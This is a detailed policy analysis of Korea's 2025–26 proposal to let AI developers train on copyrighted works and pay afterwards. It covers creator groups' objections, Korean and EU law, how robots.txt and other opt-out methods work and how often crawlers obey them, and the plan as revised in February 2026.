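Creators' organizations were more worried about owners who are easy to find. A representative of the Korea Music Copyright Association told Korea JoongAng Daily that creators would lose bargaining power if developers paid compensation instead of usage fees. An owner who licenses a work can refuse a low offer. Suppose a music catalogue would add 100 million won to a developer's profits and the owner would accept anything above 20 million. The two will agree on a price between those amounts, depending on which can more easily do without a deal. If the minister sets compensation at 30 million, the developer has no reason to offer 40 million. If the minister sets it at 10 million, the owner has to accept a loss.

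A licensor can also limit the licence to one model, require the developer to delete the dataset afterwards or demand a share of revenue. Asia IP reports that some recent deals for training data include revenue sharing. An owner who is compensated after use gets only what the scheme provides.

염 (2026), in *생성형 AI 저작권과 이중구조 보상 모델*, argues that a single payment for training is too little. 염 is an executive at an AI subsidiary of MBC, one of the broadcasters suing Naver and OpenAI, and so has some interest in the answer. 염 accepts that a student who buys books and later becomes a novelist owes their authors nothing further, but argues that a model can learn from millions of books within months and then flood the same market. 염 therefore proposes a second payment, similar to a tax, on the commercial use of finished models. Since 염 also argues that most outputs do not infringe copyright, this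 payment would compensate creators for competition rather than copying. Creators might deserve that, but so might other workers who face competition from AI, such as call center workers, and copyright law would be an odd way to provide it.

The music association's claim needs qualifying, because owners who opted out under the committee's proposal would regain the power to refuse use of their work. The association could presumably opt out on behalf of its members and then negotiate licences as before. The loss of bargaining power would fall mainly on creators who did not know about the opt-out or could not use it, and on everyone whose work a company had already used.

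Secondly, the association does not bargain freely today. Shin & Kim's *문체부의 한국음악저작권협회(KOMCA)에 대한 과징금부과 정당성 입증* (2025) explains that the culture minister must approve its rates before it can charge them. The approved formula reduces the fee to reflect the share of the music that the association manages. The association left out or replaced that reduction in contracts with a traditional music station and 38 channel operators, and the ministry fined it for overcharging. Article 106-2 of the Copyright Act also forbids a collecting society from refusing a licence without good reason. These limits make the association's licence fees closer to compensation than its argument suggests. A film studio or publisher that licenses its own works has much more to lose from a rule of paying after use.

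A compensation scheme can let the two sides negotiate the price instead of having the minister fix it. Under Article 75, broadcasters that play commercial recordings negotiate the annual amount with the performers' organization, and either side can ask the Copyright Commission to mediate if they fail to agree. The performers bargain from a weaker position than a licensor because they cannot keep their recordings off the air, but they can dispute the price. Lawmakers could give creators the same right in an AI scheme.

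A licence fee also does not guarantee that the money reaches the people who did the work. *조정치 "노래방서 내 편곡 그대로 써도 저작권료 0원"* (김, 2026) reports that music arrangers complained at a parliamentary audit in October 2026 that they received nothing when karaoke machines played their arrangements. The music association's rules assign arrangers a sixth of the total, but from 2016 to 2025 they received about 590 million of the 1.01 trillion won that the association collected for performances and reproduction, or 0.06 percent. The association's president said this had been the practice for about thirty years and agreed that it could change. The culture minister said his ministry had been ordering the association to fix it since 2006.

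## The joint statement of 13 January 2026

The committee took comments on its draft until 4 January 2026. Lee reports that on 13 January the sixteen groups demanded that the government immediately withdraw item 32 and review it in full. The Asia Business Daily's *Is It Okay to Steal Creative Works for AI?* describes a demand to withdraw the entire AI Action Plan. That is probably loose wording, since a subheading in the same newspaper's *Will Creators Be Sacrificed for AI G3?* mentions only item 32, and a songwriters' society has no obvious reason to oppose other parts of the plan, such as new data centres.

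Even the narrower demand covered more than the groups objected to. A review suited them better than a withdrawal, because Item 32 also included standard contracts and other help for a market in training data, which a withdrawal would have removed. A week later the broadcasters asked the committee for similar help.

### Who signed

Lee names all sixteen signatories, which fall roughly into five fields:

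| Field | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Music | Korea Music Copyright Association, Together Music Copyright Association, Korea Music Performers Federation, Recording Industry Association of Korea, Korea Entertainment Producers Association |
| Broadcasting and film | Korea Broadcasters Association, Korea Independent PD Association, Korea TV Writers Association, Korea Broadcasting Performers' Rights Association, Korea Scenario Writers Association, Korea Scenario Writers Union |
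| Literature and fine art | Korea Literary Arts Copyright Association, Writers Association of Korea, Korea Fine Arts Association |
| Dance | Korea Choreography Copyright Association |
| Online content | Korea Digital Content Creators Association |

The Korea Music Copyright Association and its smaller rival, the Together Music Copyright Association, are collecting societies for composers and lyricists. The performers' federation represents singers and instrumentalists, and the recording association represents record producers. The Literary Arts Copyright Association, also a collecting society, later filed an opinion supporting the broadcasters against Naver. The Broadcasting Performers' Rights Association represents actors and other screen performers, and the Independent PD Association represents programme producers who are not on the broadcasters' staff.

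Many of these groups normally bargain with one another, because broadcasters commission the independent producers, hire the writers and pay the performers. The groups could agree that AI companies should ask permission first and pay fairly, but they would probably have found it much harder to agree on how to divide the money.

### Why the broadcasters joined

Unusually, the broadcasters want to use AI as well as sell content to the companies that build it. On 20 January the heads of KBS, MBC, SBS and the educational broadcaster EBS had lunch with members of the committee. They supported its aim of making Korea one of the top three AI powers, according to the Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee and Broadcasting Association Forge Cooperation*. But they worried that Korean producers would become less competitive if they relied entirely on foreign companies' AI tools, and asked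 for models designed for Korean broadcasting. They also wanted a system for "rational transactions" in their content, as MLex's *South Korean broadcasters request system for 'rational' content deals with AI firms* (2026) translates the phrase.

The broadcasters had reason to oppose cheap training data even if they wanted good Korean models. They own decades of Korean speech, news and drama, and developers can easily identify them as the owners. Because they could sell licences to this archive, they would lose far more from a rule letting developers pay later than would a blogger whose posts nobody was going to buy. They were also already suing Naver. An official at one of the broadcasters, quoted by 이 after the last hearing, said the main thing was to win recognition of the proper value of news content. Accepting a rate set by the government would have undercut that effort.

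Yet broadcasters use commercial recordings first and pay for them later, and groups representing the performers and record producers they pay also signed the statement. The cases differ because airplay can help sell a record, while a chatbot trained on the news may draw viewers away from it. Still, broadcasters can hardly argue that payment after use is always incompatible with ownership.

The broadcasters' wish to have their own AI models could also divide the coalition. A model trained on television drama would use the work of scriptwriters, actors and independent producers. Depending on their contracts, some of them may have claims against the broadcasters similar to the broadcasters' own claims against Naver.

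### Newspapers and publishers

The Korea Newspaper Association, which represents more than 50 major newspapers according to MLex's *South Korean newspapers call for revisions to AI, copyright laws* (2025), did not sign the statement but had been campaigning separately. In March 2025 it asked the National Assembly and the government to revise the AI Basic Act and the Copyright Act. In October it complained that neither the AI Basic Act nor its draft rules required companies to disclose their training data, as MLex's *South Korean newspapers demand AI law revision over training-data issues* (2025) reports.

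The association submitted a separate opinion on the committee's plan, calling AI training without prior permission "a clear infringement of rights". It argued that publishers invest heavily in knowledge and staff to produce news, and that the law should not let AI companies take that news for little or nothing.

The word "clear" is too strong, because no Korean court had ruled on the question and fair use might cover some training. The investment argument also fits unfair competition law better than copyright law, which protects expression. The broadcasters use both laws against Naver, which seems sounder.

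Book publishers did not sign the statement either, although they had objections to the plan. Kim Si-yeol, executive director of the Korean Publishers Association, asked Korea JoongAng Daily who would want to produce high-quality works if others could use them without permission. He also expected disputes between creators and companies to become more expensive. At a meeting with the committee on 15 January, he complained that the government had given too little attention to copyright holders in its discussions of fair use, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds*.

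The Directors Guild of Korea had signed the May 2025 statement but did not sign this one. Neither did the Korea Music Content Association, which represents record labels and distributors. It belongs to a six-member music coalition whose other five members all signed, going by the list in Music Business Worldwide's *South Korea's music industry unites to declare 'war' on AI copyright infringement*.

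### The four objections

The groups called the plan "a declaration" that the government was giving up on the future of Korea's cultural industry. They gave four reasons for opposing it:

1. The plan stretches fair use too far for the sake of private companies' profits, and infringes copyright as private property. The Copyright Act seeks a balance between protection and use, but it is founded on encouraging creation through fair compensation.
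2. The government is "deceiving creators by putting forward global trends". Other countries are making it clear that AI training needs permission and are demanding more openness about training data. The government cites exceptional cases in a few countries to justify immunity for commercial use.
3. The Culture Ministry's fair use guide has already drawn criticism for protecting creators too little. Moving on to legal immunity within a few months serves only AI companies.
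4. An opt-out protects only people who can state their refusal in a machine-readable form. For individual creators without money or technical skill, this is the same as being forced to give up their rights.

They also warned that once unpaid or very cheap use became normal, restoring meaningful compensation might be impossible (Park, 2026, *South Korean creator, copyright groups oppose 'use first, pay later' stance*). This is plausible, since a developer cannot easily remove one novel from a finished model, and buyers tend to treat the last price as the starting point for the next. Korean universities did start paying for classroom copying, but only after years.

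The complaints about foreign trends and opt-outs depend on evidence from other countries and from the web, while those about property and haste can mostly be judged from Korean law.

### Copyright as property

The groups said that letting private companies use other people's intellectual property "comprehensively and for free" for commercial purposes undermined constitutional values. The committee had promised compensation in the draft, so "for free" is inaccurate. But it had said so little about how much creators would be paid, or how, that they had reason to doubt they would receive much.

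They were also imprecise about fair use. The committee considered the fair use clause, Article 35-5, too vague, so it proposed a separate exception rather than a broader reading of that clause. Under the current law, a use made for profit can still be fair use. In 2016 the National Assembly removed an explicit reference to commercial or non-profit purpose from the first fair use factor, though a court can still weigh profit against a developer without treating it as decisive.

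Article 1 of the Copyright Act only partly supports the groups' account of why creators have exclusive rights. The Act's purpose under this article is to protect the rights of authors and neighbouring rights holders and to promote the fair use of works, in order to improve and develop culture and related industries. The article does not mention compensation. The groups' account is a sensible interpretation, but an AI company could cite the aim of promoting fair use.

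Basing the case on compensation creates another problem. If the purpose of copyright is to get creators paid, a scheme that paid them well after the fact would serve that purpose, and the groups would have to argue about rates and distribution instead of principle. The Newspaper Association avoided this problem by arguing, Park reports, that copyright rests on the owner's ability to decide in advance whether anyone may use the work. On that view, even generous payment cannot replace permission, because a novelist may not want her books used to train a model at any price.

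Article 22 of the Constitution requires statutes to protect the rights of authors and artists. Article 23 guarantees property, but it leaves the content and limits of property to statute and requires owners to exercise their rights in keeping with the public welfare. The Copyright Act has long contained exceptions, some of which require no payment. In November 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld a clause that lets some businesses play commercial recordings to their customers without permission or payment if they charge nothing for the performance. If the Constitution allows that, calling copyright property is not enough by itself to rule out a paid exception for AI training.

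The Constitution may still restrict the kind of exception lawmakers can write. Under Article 37, they may limit a right only as far as necessary for aims such as public welfare, and may not destroy its essence. An exception for anonymous forum posts would probably meet this test, since developers have no practical way to ask the writers for permission. It is harder to show that a developer needs to use a newspaper's archive without permission when the newspaper is willing to sell a licence.

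The groups also compared the plan to expropriation, according to the Asia Business Daily. Article 23 requires just compensation when the state takes, uses or restricts private property out of public necessity. A training exception looks more like an ordinary limit on copyright, because the owner keeps the work and can go on selling it. Jung Jaehong, a director of the TV writers' association, told the committee that fair use had become a pretext for using assets "stored in my own vault". He would still have his script after training, but he might lose the chance to sell access to it, and perhaps some later work if producers start using the model to write scripts.

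Even if a court treated the exception as expropriation, private companies' profits would not be enough reason to strike it down. In 2009 the Constitutional Court allowed a private company to take land for an industrial complex. In 2014 it rejected a law that let private developers take land even for projects of little public benefit, such as luxury golf courses. Both decisions concerned land, but they suggest that the judges would ask how much the public gains from cheaper AI training. They would also consider the amount paid, since the court normally takes just compensation to mean the full objective value of the property. A flat rate that paid a bestselling novelist the same as a spam website might well fail that test.

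### Immunity and haste

No AI company had gained immunity by 13 January, because the committee had only recommended that two ministries prepare bills. The Copyright Act still applied to AI developers as it had in November. The Asia Business Daily describes item 32 as a provision under which companies "will not be held legally liable". In Lee's account, the groups described it more carefully, objecting to a move toward immunity.

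The word is a little misleading even for the law the committee wanted, because developers would still have had to pay compensation and respect opt-outs. An owner who had not opted out would have lost the power to stop the training, which is serious, but would have kept a claim to money.

The timetable was fast, but less so than the groups implied. The Culture Ministry had until the end of June 2026, about six and a half months after the draft appeared, to prepare an amendment, which the Assembly would then have had to pass. Lawmakers had also been discussing similar clauses since 2020, so the drafters would have had earlier work to draw on.

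The groups' complaint about the order of events was stronger. The committee asked the Culture Ministry for an exception less than three weeks after the ministry had called one unlikely, and before any company had tried to use the finished fair use guide. The committee could have waited a year to see how many developers still found the law unusable. Its worry about foreign competitors explains why it hurried, but does not show that the guide would have failed.

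The Korea Music Copyright Association signed the statement, which called the draft guide too weak, after defending the guide against the venture industry in December. The two positions are compatible because the association had denied that the guide banned commercial training outright, and someone who wants stronger protection could agree with that.

Some signatories were also more open to legislation than the demand for withdrawal suggests. At the meeting on 15 January, Jung warned that copyright holders would suffer if the government applied fair use without clear legislation. Song Youngwoong, a director of the Broadcasting Performers' Rights Association, did not reject a text and data mining exemption outright, but said the government would have to balance any such exemption with the interests of copyright holders.

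### The length of the consultation

The committee gave the public 20 days to comment on 98 tasks. Stephens calls this "extremely brief". Korea JoongAng Daily had reported an earlier deadline, on a Monday in December, so the committee may have extended the period.

Twenty days is short by Korean standards but not irregular. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to give at least 20 days' notice of policies and plans, and at least 40 days' notice of legislation. If the Act applied to the draft, the committee gave the minimum notice for a plan. The groups could reasonably reply that item 32 was a blueprint for a statute and should have had the 40-day period.

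Christmas, New Year's Day and weekends reduced the response period to 12 working days. According to 국가인공지능전략위원회, the committee held its briefing for 330 institutions and organizations on 30 December, which left two working days to respond to anything it explained there. A large broadcaster with a legal department could manage that, but a small association of choreographers would have struggled to consult its members.

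The committee continued to consult after the deadline, meeting ten organizations from both sides on 15 January and the broadcasters five days later. It did not adopt the final plan until 25 February. Creators therefore had about ten weeks to influence the text, but only those with enough political weight to get a meeting could make full use of that time.

They would also have been able to comment on the amendment itself, though perhaps only briefly. The 40-day rule covers bills that the government submits. A ministry can instead ask a member of the Assembly to sponsor its bill, and the Assembly's notice period for an ordinary amendment can be as short as ten days. Groups that waited for a bill before responding might have had half as long as the committee gave them.

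## Whether creators can refuse in practice

The groups' fourth objection was that an opt-out protects only people who can state a refusal in machine-readable form. Most refusals depend on the robots.txt file, and *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that 59 percent of the 203 artists surveyed had never heard of it. The larger problem is probably that artists usually can't edit the file on the sites that show their pictures, even though they can learn what it does in a few minutes.

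### Four ways to refuse

A robots.txt file is a short text file at the top level of a website. A crawler that follows the convention does three things:

1. It requests the file before it collects any pages.
2. It looks for its own name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler, and for the rule under that name. If its name is missing, it applies the site's general rule for all crawlers, if there is one.
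3. It skips whatever the rule closes to it and collects the rest.

Whoever runs the web server controls the robots.txt file, which applies to web addresses rather than to individual works. The file also has to name the right crawlers, because a site that blocks only GPTBot remains open to CCBot, the crawler for Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026. Of the sites that blocked AI crawlers by name, only 18 to 53 percent, depending on the country, blocked CCBot.

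A site that refuses can also lose readers, because some crawlers collect pages for both search and training. These crawlers account for more than a third of classified crawler requests, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Google and Apple let a site refuse training but stay in their search results by listing a special name, such as Google-Extended. Liu and colleagues point out that the companies can change what these names mean at any time.

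A creator can also state a refusal in the picture file itself, as metadata. *Content ARCs* (2025) describes two standards for doing this. The photo standard of IPTC, a technical body for the news industry, has a "data mining" flag that covers every kind of AI use. C2PA, a standard for recording a file's history, allows separate answers for training and other uses. The creator controls what the metadata says, and it stays in every exact copy of the file. But many websites strip metadata when they shrink an uploaded picture, and a screenshot never contains it.

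Refusing through a site's terms of service takes no technical skill, since the refusal is an ordinary sentence. However, the site's operator writes the terms, and a typical crawler does not check them. Lawenda estimates that fewer than one site in a thousand refuses training or data mining in its terms.

The fourth method is a central register, in which a creator records a refusal once and developers check their data against it. For pictures, the register can store a fingerprint, a code that software computes from the image, so that a developer can recognize a copy without metadata. A register can therefore cover copies on sites the creator has never heard of. It works only if developers consult it, and heavy editing can prevent a fingerprint match.

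None of the four reverses training that has already happened. A new line in robots.txt affects later visits, but the developer keeps the pages it has already collected. A late refusal is more useful for image datasets that consist of links, because each developer has to download the images itself. The ai.txt file is meant for this case, since the developer's software reads it when it downloads the images. Once a model is finished, the creator would depend on whatever compensation the law provided.

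### One picture on three websites

Suppose an illustrator in Busan draws a tiger. She posts the drawing on a blog platform, licenses it to a café for its website, and later a stranger reposts it on a forum without asking.

| Form of refusal | Her blog | The café's site | The forum copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | If the platform refuses for everyone or gives her a setting | If the café adds the rule | Only if the forum happens to refuse |
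| Metadata | If the platform keeps it | If the café's site keeps it | If the stranger copied the original file and the forum keeps it |
| Terms of service | The platform decides | She can require them in the licence | The forum decides |
| Register with fingerprints | If developers check it | If developers check it | If developers check it and the picture is not heavily altered |

Platforms often keep pictures on a separate server with its own robots.txt. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of refusals in a dataset of image links, therefore requested the file from addresses such as pinimg.com, where Pinterest stores its pictures. Pinterest users cannot edit that file.

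A developer could respect her wishes on the blog and the café's site and still collect a copy of the tiger from the forum. She can ask the forum to remove it, but that helps only if she finds it before a crawler does. Lawmakers could make a refusal apply to the work rather than the web address, so that refusing in one place would make it unlawful to train on any copy. But a developer could comply with that rule only if it could recognize the tiger, which again requires a register.

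### How many creators use the controls

Liu and colleagues recruited their artists through professional networks, and more than half lived in North America, so the figures may not hold for Korea. The artists were also unusually worried about AI. 83 percent had already taken action against it, and 71 percent of those used Glaze, a program that alters pictures to make their style harder to imitate. Artists who are less worried are probably even less likely to have heard of robots.txt.

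After reading a short explanation, three quarters of those new to robots.txt said they would probably use it. Of those who already knew about it, 38 had their own websites, but 27 of the 38 had never used the file to refuse, most often because they didn't know how, and nine said they had no control over it.

The researchers then examined 1,182 websites of artists listed by two American associations. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of these, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt, and none of the Wix customers had done so. Squarespace offered a button to refuse ten AI crawlers, and 17 percent of its 293 artists had switched it on.

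The Squarespace figure complicates the groups' argument, since pressing a button takes neither money nor technical skill. Some of the 83 percent who didn't press it may not have minded AI training, but given how many artists said they wanted to block crawlers, it seems likelier that most didn't know about the button. An opt-out rule would treat both kinds of artist as having agreed.

Refusal is rarer still on the web as a whole. Lawenda found it on 0.70 percent of German sites and 3.82 percent of Czech ones, the highest rate of the five countries. Sites on a list of the most popular were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to refuse as other sites. This fits the groups' claim that an opt-out favors large organizations, but it doesn't prove that small owners can't refuse. Lawenda notes that some may want AI search services to find them.

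### Whether crawlers obey

A refusal in robots.txt is a request, and a crawler can ignore it. Liu and colleagues tested this by building two websites, one that refused all crawlers and one that refused each AI crawler by name, and waiting for visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Of the nine AI crawlers that visited, seven obeyed, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, requested the file and ignored it. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, once visited without requesting the file but obeyed when the researchers directed it to the sites. Among 23 crawlers from smaller, outside services that fetch pages for chatbot apps, 20 never requested the file.

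Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, rotated four versions of the robots.txt file on a busy Duke University website, each for two weeks, and measured how crawlers' behavior changed. Average compliance across all types of bot was 62 percent when the file specified a 30-second wait between pages, and 26 percent when it banned most bots from the whole site. AI training crawlers had 77 percent compliance with the ban. OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers complied fully, and Bytespider hardly at all.

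The real compliance rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers left out any bot that made fewer than five requests under one of the versions. This could exclude a crawler that read the ban once and left. The two studies also have different results for Apple's crawler, which obeyed in the first but scored 4 percent for compliance with the ban in the second. Part of the difference may come from other scrapers calling themselves Applebot, which any scraper can do.

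Services that fetch pages to answer a user's question remain less reliable. In November 2026, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) still found that AI search services differ in whether they request robots.txt at all. These services matter less for item 32, which was about training and evaluating models. For training, the evidence suggests that a correctly written refusal stops the best-known American crawlers but does little against a company that ignores it or hides its crawler's name. There is less evidence about Korean developers, the companies the committee most wanted to help, and none of the 24 AI crawler names that Liu and colleagues studied belongs to a Korean company.

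### What courts accept as a refusal

The European Union has had an opt-out rule since 2019. Under Article 4 of its copyright directive, anyone may copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online. Courts have had to decide what counts as an appropriate manner.

The leading German case concerns LAION, a non-profit association that compiled a dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. LAION downloaded a photograph from an agency's website to check whether it matched its caption. The agency's terms banned automated programs from downloading or scraping its content, and the photographer sued. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court decided for LAION on other grounds but suggested that terms in ordinary language may be machine-readable, according to Wolters Kluwer's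 *Kneschke vs. LAION*.

The Hamburg appeal court took a stricter view on 10 December 2025. It accepted that the agency's terms were broad enough to forbid the download, as CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains, but held that they were not in a valid form. Software must be able to interpret a refusal well enough to exclude the work automatically, and in 2021, when LAION made its copy, software could not do that with ordinary prose. In *LAION Round 2* (2025), Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result for copying done in 2025, since language models can now read such terms.

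If that is right, the test will become easier for creators to meet as AI improves. An illustrator with her own website could refuse in one plain sentence. But she would still need the platform's cooperation to refuse on a blog where the platform sets the terms.

The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 (CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) has the notice in English). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the ruling date. The judges may not settle the question of form, because the appeal court also held that a separate exception for scientific research protected LAION, and owners cannot opt out of that exception.

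Courts elsewhere in the EU have differed on what creators must do to refuse. In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, an Amsterdam court found that Dutch news publishers' robots.txt file, which excluded only certain AI crawlers, was insufficient. A Danish court decided in October 2025 that a ban on scraping written on an ordinary web page could be enough.

Korean lawmakers could avoid some of this by listing the accepted forms in the statute, but Europe has struggled to produce such a list. The European Commission began consulting on one in December 2025 and had not published it by October 2026, according to Lawenda. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* counts at least ten independent ways for publishers to signal a refusal. IPTC recommends thirteen techniques, which a newspaper's web team might manage but an illustrator will not.

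The EU Intellectual Property Office reached a similar view in *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025). It found no single standard for refusing, and most of the parties it consulted saw robots.txt as an imperfect, temporary solution, according to CMS's *EUIPO unpacks copyright risks in the age of GenAI*. The British government abandoned its own opt-out proposal in March 2026, partly because of doubts about whether an opt-out could work.

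### Letting someone else refuse

Supporters of an opt-out can reply that creators need not do any of this themselves, because a platform can refuse for all its users at once. In August and September 2026, Shoptet, a Czech company that hosts online shops, added a line to its customers' robots.txt files refusing AI training, unless they chose otherwise. Lawenda calculates that without it the share of Czech sites that refuse would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent. Across the companies studied, refusals covered 60 to 95 percent of customers' sites when they were on by default, and at most 2.1 percent when customers had to switch them on.

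If Korean blog platforms did the same, most of the groups' technical objection would no longer apply to anything posted there. But the platforms may not want to. Naver runs a large blog service and also trains language models. A rule against outside crawlers also would not stop a platform from using its members' posts itself. It is also unsettled in Europe whether a default the owner never chose counts as a refusal.

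A collecting society has a clearer mandate to refuse. GEMA, which licenses music in Germany, changed its membership contract in 2022 so that it could refuse data mining on its members' behalf. Since 2023 it has also required the websites it licenses to declare a refusal, according to the Munich judgment LG München I (2025). This requirement covers works on other people's sites, where a songwriter could hardly secure a refusal alone. GEMA also published a refusal in the legal notice on its own website, according to LG München I (2026). That refusal is probably weaker, because a crawler can copy lyrics from a fan page without visiting GEMA's site.

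The Korea Music Copyright Association and the literary society that signed the January statement could ask their members for the same power. But amateurs who post stories or drawings online often belong to no society, so a public register would be more useful to them. The EU office recommended linked databases of refusals, run with help from public institutions, according to CADE's *EUIPO study highlights legal gaps and policy needs in AI and copyright*.

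Requiring permission first would also take a lot of work. If a dataset contained works by a million people and a developer spent ten minutes looking for each one, the search would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person, before anyone discussed a price. Many of those people would never answer, and some wouldn't care. An opt-out requires effort only from those who object, so it may well take less work in total.

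Besides the total effort involved, it matters who has to do the work and who is harmed by mistakes. Under an opt-out, a creator who makes a mistake loses control of her work, while the developer who benefits has engineers and software to do the checking. The difficulty of finding owners also doesn't justify an opt-out for those who are easy to find, such as newspapers.

Collective licences that also cover non-members are a possible compromise. A developer would pay one collecting society for a whole category of works, including those whose owners nobody has found. Several EU countries allow this for press publications, according to the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire regarding lessons learned on Article 15 of the CDSM Directive* (2025). Several also reported that no society had gained approval or that nobody had signed a deal, so the approach remains unproven.

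### Refusal under Korean law

The opt-out in the committee's December draft would have depended on the disclosure that the draft also proposed. That disclosure would need to be fairly detailed, because an illustrator can't tell from a description such as "images from public websites" whether a company respected her refusal.

Robots.txt already gives Korean site owners some protection without a new copyright exception, because bypassing the file counts against a developer under the February 2026 fair use guide. For now, owners who have never heard of robots.txt don't give up any rights by not using it.

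The government could also add refusals and image fingerprints to Korea's existing copyright register and require developers to check it before each training run. The illustrator would have to register her tiger picture only once, and that registration would also cover the forum copy. She would still have to know that the register existed, and a developer that had trained on the picture the year before would keep its model.

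## From the January meeting to the final plan of February 2026

Two days after the sixteen groups issued their statement, the committee discussed item 32 with both sides at an open meeting. Ten organizations from the creative and AI industries took part on 15 January 2026, according to MLex. The committee explained how it meant to treat different kinds of work, and this explanation was much narrower than its December one.

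### Three kinds of case

The Asia Business Daily reports that the committee divided the problem as follows:

1. Some works have a clear owner and an established market, such as news, books, music and video. Use first, pay later does not apply to them. Developers should consult the owner beforehand, and the government will encourage deals.
2. Other works have no market or no clear owner, such as online posts. The government will help owners refuse, promote the use of works whose owners have not refused, and try to create a market.
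3. Some uses benefit the public and the wider AI industry. Fair use should cover these. The committee's example was the independent AI foundation model project, in which the Science Ministry backs Korean companies building general-purpose models.

The exclusion of news and music looks more like a retreat than a clarification, which is how the newspaper presents it. As Korea JoongAng Daily described it, the rule the committee was considering in December would have covered any newspaper that had not yet posted a refusal on its website. Baek Eun-ok had talked in December of broadly allowing AI training, but she told the January meeting that the aim was to remove obstacles to deals where the owner was unclear or no collecting society existed.

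The committee may have intended something like this from the start. Its draft had proposed standard licensing contracts, which would be unnecessary if the law let everyone use the works without a licence. Still, newspapers and the music association left the meeting with an assurance they had not had before.

### The industry's case

Three trade associations argued for acting quickly. Park Yeonjeong of the Korea Artificial Intelligence and Software Industry Association said this was the "golden time" that would decide whether Korea became a leading or a subordinate nation in AI. Choi Jiyoung of the Korea Startup Forum said Japan was moving quickly on AI policy. She warned that Korea could lose control of its own industry if it paid too much attention to copyright disputes, and asked for a quick compromise.

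The strongest part of the argument concerns dependence on foreign companies. If Korean hospitals and ministries run on foreign models, foreign companies will set the price and decide how much effort to put into Korean. A delay of a year or two could do lasting damage, since customers who have built their systems around one model may be reluctant to switch. The broadcasters, who opposed the industry on copyright, also worried about this dependence.

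However, this is mainly an argument for getting good data to Korean developers quickly, and an exception for the open web would only partly achieve that. In the final text of item 32, the committee itself (국가인공지능전략위원회) observes that the largest foreign companies are now investing heavily in material they can't find on the internet, such as books, examination papers and broadcast recordings. An exception would let Korean companies catch up on web data, but they would still need deals with publishers and broadcasters for the rest. A long dispute over the exception could make those deals harder to get.

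Park also argued that small companies cannot realistically get permission for every work. Negotiating a contract takes about as much of a lawyer's time for a startup as for a company a thousand times larger, so a rule requiring permission costs the startup far more relative to its size. The argument is weaker for music and news, where a startup could get much of what it wants from a few sellers.

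Cho Younggi of the Korea Internet Corporations Association doubted that payment could work. He said he did not think anyone would agree to a framework for calculating compensation, even if the government created one, and that startups with little money would struggle with the procedures.

If Cho is right about the disagreement, a delay in settling the price would hurt only the owner under "use first, pay later", because the developer would already have the work. Under a licensing rule, the delay would also hurt the developer, who could not use the work until the two sides agreed on a price. Cho meant his prediction as a warning about the burden on startups, but it also gives creators a good reason to insist on a price in advance.

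### The creators' case

Shin Hansoo, who chairs the Korea Newspaper Association's digital council, called data the private property of copyright holders. He said an AI industry could last only if the government first set clear principles for protecting them, and that it should give this the same importance as technological progress. Kim Si-yeol of the Korean Publishers Association said AI development should not depend on sacrifices by copyright holders, and asked for proper payment and more deals.

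Their best argument is that developers need a continuing supply of new work. A model trained on last year's news has no information about this year's election, so its developer will want newspapers' new articles too. If the developer pays too little, newspapers have less money for reporting, and the developer eventually gets worse data. Licence fees for AI training may be only a small part of a newspaper's income, so a newspaper would rarely close just because it didn't receive them. The loss would be more serious if readers also started getting their news from chatbots.

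The writers and performers at the meeting demanded clear and balanced legislation, which showed that they were mostly concerned about the form of any new rule. None of the creators' representatives quoted in the press asked for a ban on AI training. Kim asked for more deals, which was close to what the committee had just promised for works with a market.

The remaining works were those without a market, and their creators had little representation at the meeting. Every speaker named in the Asia Business Daily represented an industry or an organized profession. Amateurs who post stories on forums have no association to represent them, although the committee was proposing to apply "use first, pay later" mainly to people like them.

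The government also promised a plan by the second quarter to support cultural content businesses, including an AI content fund and money for joint projects between AI companies and companies that own intellectual property. A film studio might benefit, but a novelist whose books a developer had already used would get nothing from the fund, which would help businesses that adopt AI.

### Lunch with the broadcasters

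On 20 January the committee's vice chair, Lim Moon-young, had lunch with the heads of the four broadcasters. Baek and Yoo Jaeyeon, who leads the committee's work on social issues, also attended. The broadcasters proposed what they called a strategy to protect "media content sovereignty". It combined their requests for Korean models suited to broadcasting and for an orderly trade in training data.

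The Asia Business Daily reports that Baek and Yoo replied that the committee would work with ministries to help Korean content through AI, get the AI industry good data and secure fair rights for copyright holders. Lim said that AI and media were no longer in a zero-sum game. He is right that a licence can benefit both sides, but they still have to divide the gain, and the more a developer pays a broadcaster, the less of that gain the developer keeps.

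The broadcasters had already won their most important point five days before the lunch, when the committee excluded news and video from "use first, pay later". At the lunch, they could only improve the terms of a trade that both sides now said they wanted.

### Item 32 before and after

The committee reported its revised plan to the cabinet on 10 February and made further changes, according to Lee, before adopting it on 25 February. Item 32 kept its number and title.

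The table compares the two versions. The draft column relies on the accounts by Stephens, Korea JoongAng Daily and Park.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final plan, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for training on web data | Proposes "explicit exceptions" in the Copyright Act | Still calls an exception "desirable", but asks the Culture Ministry for "legal and institutional improvements" |
| Works with a clear owner and a market | Use first, pay later unless the owner opts out | Government support for deals |
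| Works without a market | Use first, pay later unless the owner opts out | Training allowed if access is lawful and the owner has not refused or is unclear, with revenue sharing later |
| Copyright Act | Amendment by the second quarter of 2026 | Proposals by the second quarter, bill by the third |
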